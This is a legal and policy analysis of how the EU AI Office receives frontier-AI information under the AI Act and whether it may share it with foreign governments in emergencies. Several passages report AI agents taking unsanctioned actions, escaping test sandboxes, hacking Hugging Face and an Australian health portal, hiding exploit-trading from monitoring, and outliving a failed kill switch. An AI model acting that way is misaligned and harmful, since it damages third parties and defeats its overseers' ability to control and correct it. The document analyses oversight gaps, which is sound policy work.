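# Sharing EU-held information on frontier AI with the United States, the United Kingdom and other governments

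## Why governments may need the AI Office's information

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Part of it concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, called a provider in the Act, must give the European Commission information about the model. Providers of the most capable models must give the most: documents on how they test for severe risks, reports of serious incidents, and answers to the Commission's formal questions. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, receives this material, most of which is confidential.

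Suppose a provider writes to the AI Office about a model in use worldwide. The company's testers have found that the model can break into a common type of hospital software almost unaided, and it appears from the logs that a customer has begun to try. Hospitals in France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia all run this software. May the AI Office share the provider's report with the British, American and Australian governments?

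Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 78*, lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU where this is necessary and the two sides have concluded a confidentiality arrangement. A foreign AI safety body may not meet these conditions, because it may not count as a regulatory authority or may not be covered by such an arrangement.

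### Who can demand information and who has to ask

The AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, request information and corrective measures from providers, and apply sanctions, according to its *European AI Office* page. The AI Office does this work, and its full powers took effect in August 2026. Before then, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, wrote to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, open their models to the AI Office.

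After revelations about Anthropic's model Mythos, Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity for this. According to Virkkunen's figures, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos.

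Forty people is a small staff for the job. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). An office this small may need a foreign institute's help to understand what a provider has told it about as much as the institute needs the warning. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI Office with its British counterpart and credited the British with evaluations of 16 models and the AI Office with none. That was more than a year before the AI Office gained its full powers, but such experience takes time to build.

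The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in November 2023, which calls itself a research organisation within government. It tests frontier models, the most capable models of the day, often before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill.

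The British government mostly learns what companies choose to show it, though that may change. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a dedicated UK regulator with the power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Ministers have not gone that far. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, as eWeek reports in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In October he announced that the government would consider legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) lists this among several measures against AI-driven risks.

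The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It too works by agreement with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, begun in 2024, continue under updated memoranda. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes both companies' work with CAISI and UK AISI as voluntary.

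Companies nonetheless volunteer a substantial amount to CAISI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do without those restrictions. CAISI can test in classified environments, and evaluators from elsewhere in the US government may take part.

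Of the three bodies, only the AI Office can compel developers to provide information. But the two institutes often get access to models before release, and this affects who would gain from the AI Office's information. The US government may already know about a capability that an American company showed to CAISI. It would gain more from reports of problems after release and from information about providers that have no agreement with CAISI. The five developers that NIST and Axios name all belong to American companies. A French or Chinese developer that sells a model in the EU must answer the AI Office's questions but not CAISI's. The UK's access to American models is less secure than the US government's, and a government with no testing agreements would gain the most.

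### Why not leave it to the provider?

The provider in the hospital example could contact the UK government directly. EU confidentiality law does not stop a company from disclosing its own secrets, and in many emergencies this would be fastest. But the events of September 2026 are a reason not to count on providers to do so.

That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model and said that the model was available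 only to a set of US organisations. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

In this case, a voluntary channel between a company and a foreign government closed for 17 days because another government asked, and some emergencies are over sooner than that. The case is limited evidence of what would happen in an emergency, because the request concerned models rather than warnings about them, and UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. An American company might well behave differently with hospitals at risk. The AI Office would not always have been able to supply the missing information, since it may hold little or nothing about a model that a provider confines to US organisations and never places on the EU market.

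### What counts as a capability emergency

A capability emergency is a situation in which a model's newly found capability, or a loss of control over the model, could cause serious harm in several countries within days or weeks. This is a working term that does not appear in the AI Act. It covers only fast, cross-border harm because governments have time to negotiate when harm builds over years, and the AI Office has little reason to contact the US government when harm stays in one member state.

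Some emergencies begin with a test result. Nobody has come to harm yet, and the provider may still hold the model back or add safeguards, but testers now know that the model can do something dangerous. UK AISI's own work gives a mild example. In 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, with agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it recorded 19 actions that nobody had sanctioned, and eWeek reports that it found no resulting harm in the real world. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.)

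AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language widely used on the web, and on 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites to protect themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The shutdowns are a clear example of how a government can use a warning to take systems offline before an attacker reaches them. It can do this only if the warning arrives in time.

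In other cases, a model or somebody using it is already doing damage, and the provider can still cut off the user or shut the model down. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal and gained unauthorised access to files. Australian officials disclosed the breach about three months later, on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Days after that, OpenAI disclosed breaches at US federal agencies. A foreign government needs to know which systems the agent has touched and what traces it leaves, so that its own staff can look for them. A general account of the model's abilities would be less useful.

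The worst case is that the model is stolen or escapes. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it without the developer's safeguards. Once the weights are on someone else's servers, the provider can't withdraw the model, even if the AI Office orders it to. Theft can happen quickly. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters released in April 2025, Chinese spies copy an American company's best model in an operation whose active part takes under two hours.

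The press also uses "escape" for a less final event, in which an agent gets out of its sandbox, the closed environment where a developer tests it. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of the September disclosures, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all confirmed containment failures. In one case, on 20 September, an automated kill switch failed and the model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Because the engineers could still stop it, this case belongs with incidents in progress. If the agent had copied the weights elsewhere during those two hours, the AI Office would then have been dealing with a different kind of emergency.

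### Short timelines

Governments' need for the AI Office's information looks most urgent to people who expect very capable AI before 2030. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which an AI that matches the best human programmers, and works much faster, arrives in early 2027. By July 2025 its forecasters had moved their median estimate a year and a half later, though they still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. If they are even roughly right, a government's information about a company's models may be out of date within a quarter. In the scenario, the leading company also keeps its strongest models in-house to speed up its own research. Foreign officials cannot try those models themselves, so they depend on someone telling them what the models can do.

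In the scenario, America's allies are "out of the loop" in May 2027. The company had promised to share models with UK AISI before deployment, but it took this to mean only external deployment, so the UK government learns nothing about the models in internal use. The White House waits until August to give its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance useful information and limited access to the company's latest model.

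The scenario in *AI 2027* is not evidence of what will happen, and in the September episode a government's request, rather than a clever reading of "deployment", kept a model from British testers. But EU law may also have the gap that *AI 2027* describes. Uuk, citing reporting by the New York Times, writes that when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the breach fell into a murky area because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. In such a case, the AI Office might be in London's position, with no information to pass on.

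Europe also has its own reason to want information shared in both directions. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of experts in a personal capacity, concentrates on securing access to foreign frontier AI because a successful European project would cost so much. If Europe relies on foreign AI, it will want warnings from Washington at least as often as it has warnings to give, and it will find them easier to ask for if it has information to offer in return.

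Governments have reason to want a channel for sharing information even if they do not accept these timelines, because the website shutdowns and the Australian breach happened with the models of 2026. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes as having "a strengthened focus on sharing of information on frontier AI risks and capabilities". Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Officials could still exchange information quietly, but his position will not make an agreement to do so easier to sign.

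The case against sharing is mostly that the information could leak. Thurnherr and colleagues sorted the possible joint work of the AI Office and UK AISI by how closely the two should cooperate. They count urgency as a reason to work together and sensitive or proprietary information as a reason to work separately, since each additional recipient gives attackers another place to steal it from. They would have the two bodies share incident reports through regular channels but handle highly sensitive incidents, such as cyberattacks on AI companies, separately. A capability emergency is both urgent and sensitive, so their criteria give reasons both for and against cooperating. A full account of how a model breaks into hospital software, for example, would be as useful to a thief as to the hospitals. Much may depend on how little of that account has to be shared, since a hospital in Manchester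 can disconnect a server without knowing how the attack works.

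## What the AI Office receives, and when

The information the AI Office can share with another government depends on what it has received so far. Providers send some information at fixed moments, such as a model's release, and some only when the office asks. They may never have to send anything about certain models.

Providers have owed the European Commission most of this since 2 August 2025, a year before it could punish them for not providing it. The Commission explains in an FAQ on its enforcement powers that the AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers.

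Providers of models with systemic risk have the heaviest duties. These are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations).

### Before and at release

The AI Office usually receives a notification first. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Companies plan the computing for large training runs in advance, so the notification can arrive while the model is still in training. The provider only has to show that the model meets the test, though it may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting it. The AI Office therefore learns early that a powerful model is coming,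 but may not learn what the model can do, such as whether it can break into hospital software.

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative. It must also publish a list of these models, leaving out trade secrets, so foreign governments can look up a model's status.

Most of the other material follows a timetable in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission reports that most relevant providers have signed. A company that has not signed must still meet the Act's requirements, but the Code's deadlines do not apply to it. The contents and deadlines below come from the Code's safety and security chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security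 Chapter*. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that this chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

A signatory first writes a framework, its general rules for assessing and reducing the risks of its models. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days after that, so the Office receives it about a week before release at the latest. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built. Foreign governments would like to see these forecasts.

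The model report is much more detailed. It describes the model's architecture, training and abilities, and includes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any conversation). The company also has to justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold.

The company also gives the AI Office every test result that bears on the model's systemic risks, explains how it ran and scored the tests, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Every report must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company compares the model as released with the model after testers have done their best to draw out its full capabilities.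 The report also describes how the company protects the model's weights and outlines its plans for the model's development over the next six months.

The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may redact passages only where national security laws that apply to it require this. For an American company, that exception might cover results from classified tests by CAISI. The US government would already have those results, but the British government could not get them from the AI Office.

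A company may also send the full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report at once. The interim report gives the company's reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the test results. For the first three weeks after a release, the AI Office may therefore know that a company considers its model safe without having seen the evidence, while UK AISI may already have tested the model.

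The AI Office receives technical documentation under Article 53 only if it asks for it. Under the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories agree to keep this documentation up to date and provide it "upon request". The office can also ask on behalf of national authorities. Companies whose models carry systemic risk must keep a detailed description of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards available to the office for at least ten years after release. An official who needs the architecture at short notice may therefore find that the office is entitled to it but has never requested it.

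### When something goes wrong

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code sets a deadline for this in days, which depends on the harm the model directly or indirectly led to.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
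| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply when the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The Code allows departures from them in exceptional circumstances. The shortest deadlines are for attacks on infrastructure and computer systems, which suits capability emergencies because these harms are the most likely to cross borders within days.

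The first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and what the company has done or recommends that authorities do. The company can leave the root cause for later, including the inputs that led the model to act and any safeguards that failed. It must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first report may be enough for a foreign government that wants to know which systems to check, but a safety institute trying to find out whether other models could do the same will probably have to wait for the root cause.

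The reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, recounts a presentation by OpenAI staff about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents had been trading exploits on a shared message board, and OpenAI's monitoring missed it. Staff discovered the exchanges about two months later, through an unrelated outage.

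A larger gap concerns dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. In the hospital example, if the customer succeeds in breaking in, the company has five days to report, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts the hospital. If every attempt fails, this is a "near miss" under the Code and does not by itself require an incident report.

The company should instead update its model report, since the new capability undermines its reasons for thinking the model acceptable. But it only has to finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" and then send it within five business days of approving it. It can take another 15 business days if it sends an interim version. The Code therefore sets no fixed deadline for the warning that would do the most good, the one that comes before the first successful attack. Signatories must also provide regular updates on their most capable models,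 but only every six months, which is much too slow.

Warnings can also come from sources other than the company itself. The Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send it a "qualified alert" about a model. Under *Article 90*, the alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons, and it may include information the panel gathered itself. The Commission can respond by designating the model as one with systemic risk or by evaluating it. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has also opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. An employee who thinks the company is taking longer than its "reasonable amount of time" could use the whistleblower tool.

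### What the office can demand

The AI Office does not have to wait for any of this, because Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand information from a provider based anywhere in the world. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a refusal is itself punishable. According to Euractiv's account of the first requests, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Fines for breaches of the rules can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

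The office can also test a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so to check whether a provider complies, if the answers to its questions were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. An emergency would fit the second ground, so the office would not need to send questions first. It would have to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, so in most emergencies the office would have to consult its members between meetings.

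The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to demand the same access as the company's own employees have, including to the weights and the computers that host the model. A company cannot satisfy such a demand with an ordinary customer account. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. The Commission sets the time limit in each decision, and the regulation contains no minimum, so the limit could in principle be a few days. It is unclear whether the office could assemble the people and tests that quickly, though it can appoint outside experts and choose members of the Scientific Panel without a call for applications.

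### Spring 2026, before the powers

The Commission did not yet have these enforcement powers in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws alarmed governments. Anthropic had limited access to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without obtaining access, while UK AISI had already tested the model directly. UK AISI had no legal power over Anthropic.

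OpenAI meanwhile offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a new model. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed the offer but could not yet say who would use it. He named the AI Office, ENISA and the Commission's digital department as candidates. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, he did not answer directly.

Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic later offered ENISA access to Mythos. This was progress for the EU, but ENISA is a separate agency from the AI Office, and offering access is different from being required to provide it. An official trying to find out what the EU knows about a model would have to ask at least two bodies.

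### The first formal questions

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. This date comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in their dealings with the EU. Press accounts have later dates because those are their publication dates. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, on requests sent that week, and MLex (2026) described the same requests on 7 September.

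The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft by humans or by an AI. The Commission also asked how much access companies give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

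The requests also covered copyright, which probably accounts for many of them. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, and MLex gives the same figure for the requests as a whole. The security questions went to only some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission was already in close contact with several of them.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they were among them, and none immediately replied. MLex describes the recipients as companies "worldwide", which could include Chinese developers, but none of these accounts names one. The AI Office may therefore have no answers from Chinese developers to share.

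On 9 November, eleven weeks after the requests went out, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office was still analysing the companies' replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that she also disclosed a second round of questions, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. These concerned incidents in the preceding months in which the companies' agents had escaped from test environments and caused damage at other companies.

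*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many such incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and which models were responsible. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen's explanation in Lisbon is the best public evidence of what the AI Office lacks. She said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission did not have the overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also thinks the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If she is right, stricter reporting duties would only partly help, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

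The reliability of the information is also uncertain. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the research and advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until it can, a foreign government that receives a model report from Brussels will mostly be reading the company's own claims.

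### Does the law cover a model that escapes its test?

The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and OpenAI was testing them internally. This has led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had any duty to report the attack to the AI Office.

Küsters thinks it probably had none. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and he reads the duty to report serious incidents in Article 55(1)(c) as applying only to providers of models already on the market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so on this reading the duties do not apply to an unreleased model.

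The opposing argument starts from Article 2(8) itself, which does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. An escape does not fit this wording neatly, because OpenAI never chose to test its models on Hugging Face's servers. But it would be odd if the law covered a company that deliberately tests a model in real-world conditions and not one whose model ends up there by accident. Uuk, who heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

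The Commission takes a different view. It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as this testing, "might" amount to placing it on the market. Its *General FAQ* indicates why, since it extends the rules to models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. An attack on a European website, such as the one on a German site that came to light a few weeks after the Hugging Face case, could plausibly meet the second condition.

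The Code gives the Commission some further support. Its signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and its introduction includes development before release in that lifecycle. But the Code takes its definitions from the Act, so a company could argue that an unreleased model is not a "model" under the Code either.

The wording of the Act supports Küsters's case while a model stays inside the company, but his case weakens once the model harms somebody in the EU. This leaves no clear rule, and the Commission intends to assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Küsters wants the Commission to settle the matter in the Code or in guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents despite the uncertainty, and Virkkunen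 describes this as something they must always do. The danger is that another company takes legal advice during an emergency and decides that it does not have to report.

### Models kept out of the EU

A company can also avoid the duties, without any dispute about testing, by offering a model only to American organisations. Article 2(1)(a), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, which this company has not done. The model report is due when the model enters the EU market, so the company would never have to submit one for that model. The duty to report incidents is at best uncertain and would again depend on the Commission's argument about effects on people in the Union.

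Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which is available only to US organisations, may be such a case. Companies restrict models this way partly because they consider them dangerous, so the AI Office may know less about the models that most worry governments than about others.

The AI Office might still know something about the model. If the company sells another model in the EU, its report on that model must say in general terms how more advanced models may differ and what safeguards it plans for them. Its framework must also include the forecast of when it will reach the next risk tier. An official could learn from these documents that a much stronger model was on its way, and roughly when, but not that the model had begun attacking hospitals or which software it was using to get in.

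## Which information is protected, and how strongly

The provider's report on the hospital software would contain the name of the software, the model's test results, the method of attack, and perhaps the name of the employee who first noticed the problem. Article 78 of the AI Act covers the whole report, but EU law protects some of these details much more strongly than others. An official who knows which details have stronger protection may be able to send a useful warning while withholding the most sensitive ones.

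### What Article 78 requires

Article 78(1) requires the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify products, and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. Articles 53 and 55 expressly extend this duty to information that model providers hand over, including trade secrets. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167* page, the aim is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities.

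The article lists five interests that this secrecy should protect in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

Only the first of these belongs mainly to the provider. If a company agrees to let the AI Office publish how its model attacks hospitals, the office must still consider public security. Security can also be a reason to disclose, because warning hospitals makes them safer. Article 78(4) preserves existing rights and duties to issue warnings.

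Article 78 protects trade secrets except in the cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest or protecting a legitimate interest that the law recognises. An official could argue that saving patients' lives is such an interest. But the exception would be a weak basis for an emergency disclosure on its own, because the directive mainly concerns lawsuits over stolen or leaked secrets, and the exception doesn't apply to the other four interests that Article 78 protects.

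Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

Article 78(3) requires consultation before disclosure only for information that national authorities exchange in confidence, with each other or with the Commission, about certain high-risk systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities. If disclosure would endanger public and national security, the authority that supplied the information and the body using the system must be consulted first. A provider's report about a general-purpose model attacking hospitals would not normally fall under this rule, so Article 78 gives the provider no general right to be consulted. The competition cases discussed below may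 give it one.

The July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not appear to have changed any of this. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) covers the main changes, and none concerns Article 78. An overview could omit a small edit, so an official should check the consolidated text before relying on the exact wording. The amendment means the AI Office will have more confidential information to protect. The office now has exclusive responsibility for certain AI systems, including many whose developer also built the underlying model, and it has powers of inspection.

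### Duties that bind Commission staff anyway

Commission officials would have a duty of secrecy even without Article 78. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids them to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs. The duty continues after they leave their jobs. An AI Office employee therefore can't give UK AISI a confidential incident report, however good the reason, unless the office has a legal basis for sharing it.

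Not everything in a regulator's files is secret. Counsel's *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Baumeister* summarises a case about Germany's financial supervisor, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that information from a supervised firm was confidential only if it was not public and its disclosure was likely to harm the firm, a third party or the supervision itself. The case concerned a directive on financial markets, so it does not settle what Article 78 means. But if the courts took the same approach to AI, a provider could not make a whole report secret just by marking it "confidential".

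Members of the public can ask for the Commission's documents under Regulation 1049/2001, subject to the exceptions in Article 4. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, international relations or a person's privacy. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests, court proceedings or investigations, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The European Commission's *Public access to documents held by institutions of the EC* (2007) describes professional secrecy as a counterweight to transparency and acknowledges that the relationship between public access and some of the more specific secrecy rules needed clarifying.

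This regulation is a poor way to warn a foreign government, because a document released under it is available to everyone, including attackers. It matters more after the AI Office has shared information. A journalist could then ask for the office's letters to the UK government, and the Commission would have to decide whether releasing them would damage security or relations with the United Kingdom.

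### When the Commission is considering a fine

The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 sets more detailed confidentiality rules, including some for the outside experts who evaluate models for the AI Office. These experts must comply with Article 78 and Article 339, and the Commission must assess their information security before appointing them. It can dismiss an expert who fails to keep business secrets safe.

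Most of the other confidentiality rules apply only once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. The company under investigation then has a right to see the evidence, which may include other companies' secrets. As a rule, the Commission shows the unredacted documents only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whose names it has received in advance. They may not pass the contents to their client, and the Commission can require them to read the documents on its premises.

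A company whose documents are in the file may have to justify its secrecy claims document by document and supply a redacted version. If it misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must tell the company and give it one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information. A contested disclosure therefore takes at least two weeks, which would be far too slow in the hospital example.

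This delay would probably not apply to the hospital report, because the provider would have sent it under its ordinary duty to report incidents. The two one-week periods cover only information that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has already opened. Even in such proceedings, the ban on disclosure applies "unless otherwise provided for" in the AI Act, so the Commission could argue that Article 78(5) sets its own conditions for exchanges with foreign regulators. No court has ruled on this argument.

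The rules could also affect what foreign governments send to Brussels. Anyone who volunteers documents for such proceedings is taken to agree that the investigated company's representatives may see them. If UK AISI supplied test results on a model, the developer's outside lawyers might read them. The regulation excludes confidential information belonging to "other competent authorities" from the company's right of access, but does not make clear whether these include authorities outside the EU.

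### Three competition cases

No rule sets out how to hear a provider before sharing its ordinary reports, so the best guide is older case law on competition investigations, where the Commission has long collected companies' secrets and has sometimes wanted to pass them on.

The first case, AKZO Chemie (1986), began when ECS complained to the Commission about AKZO. The Commission obtained documents from AKZO's offices, AKZO identified the confidential ones, and the Commission gave some of the documents to ECS (Stuart, *Akzo Chemie BV and Akzo Chemie UK Ltd. v. Commission*). The Court held that the Commission may decide whether a document contains business secrets, but only after hearing the company. It must then give the company a reasoned decision and a chance to challenge it in court before disclosing the document.

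ECS was a private complainant, but the European Court of Justice extended the same reasoning to governments in *Samenwerkende Elektriciteits-Produktiebedrijven (SEP) NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), which makes that case the closest precedent for sharing by the AI Office.

SEP, a Dutch electricity company, had bought gas from the Norwegian company Statoil as well as from its usual supplier, Gasunie. The Commission demanded a copy of the Statoil contract. SEP's main worry was that the Commission would then send it to the Dutch authorities, as it normally did with important documents. The Dutch state owned half of Gasunie, and a Dutch minister approved its basic sales policy. That minister's ministry might therefore learn the prices and terms that Statoil, Gasunie's rival, was offering SEP.

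The Court of Justice rejected a lower court's view that SEP was sufficiently protected because EU law barred national officials from disclosing the information or using it for other purposes. It held that officials who had read the contract could not be expected to develop "acute amnesia" when they made decisions about Gasunie. If a company makes a relevant claim that a document should be kept confidential from a national authority, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and give the company a chance to challenge it before sending the document to that authority.

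SEP still lost its appeal and had to give the Commission the contract, because handing it over did not entitle the Commission to pass it to the Dutch authorities. In *Postbank NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1996), the Court of First Instance similarly allowed a company to challenge a Commission decision that let others use investigation documents in national courts.

The argument for hearing the company seems at least as strong when the recipient is a foreign government. The Dutch officials were bound by EU secrecy rules, whereas British or American officials would be bound only by their own laws and whatever they had promised the EU. The problem of amnesia also arises with AI. If a safety institute passes the method of attack to an intelligence agency, the agency will still know how the attack works, even if it has promised to use it only for defence.

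Some differences also favour sharing. SEP feared commercial harm from the Dutch state, which owned half of its main gas supplier, whereas a safety institute does not usually have a stake in an AI company. A government that has invested in a rival developer would be much closer to the Dutch state's position. Another difference is that neither AKZO nor SEP involved a risk that people might die while the Commission waited for comments.

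The judgments do not set a minimum time for the hearing. Under the Commission's competition procedure, described in the chapter *Access to File, Confidentiality and Business Secrets*, the Commission must give the company written notice with reasons and a time limit for comments. A company that objects can then go to a hearing officer. The AI Office could use a much shorter version, in which it sends the provider the exact text it wants to share, names the recipient, and asks for objections within a few hours. When it first receives a model report, it could also ask which passages the provider would object to sharing, so that part of any dispute is settled before an emergency.

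A hearing of a few hours would leave the provider little time to reach a court. Under Article 278 of the Treaty, bringing a case does not automatically suspend a decision, so the provider would also have to ask the court for a suspension. Judges might accept such a short hearing if the danger was real and the office had shared no more than it needed to. They would be less likely to accept it if the office had sent the whole model report when a paragraph would have been enough.

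### When a disclosure harms someone

A court cannot make information secret again after another government has read it, so a successful claim may bring only damages. The main case on this is Adams (1985), about a man who had trusted the Commission to keep his identity secret.

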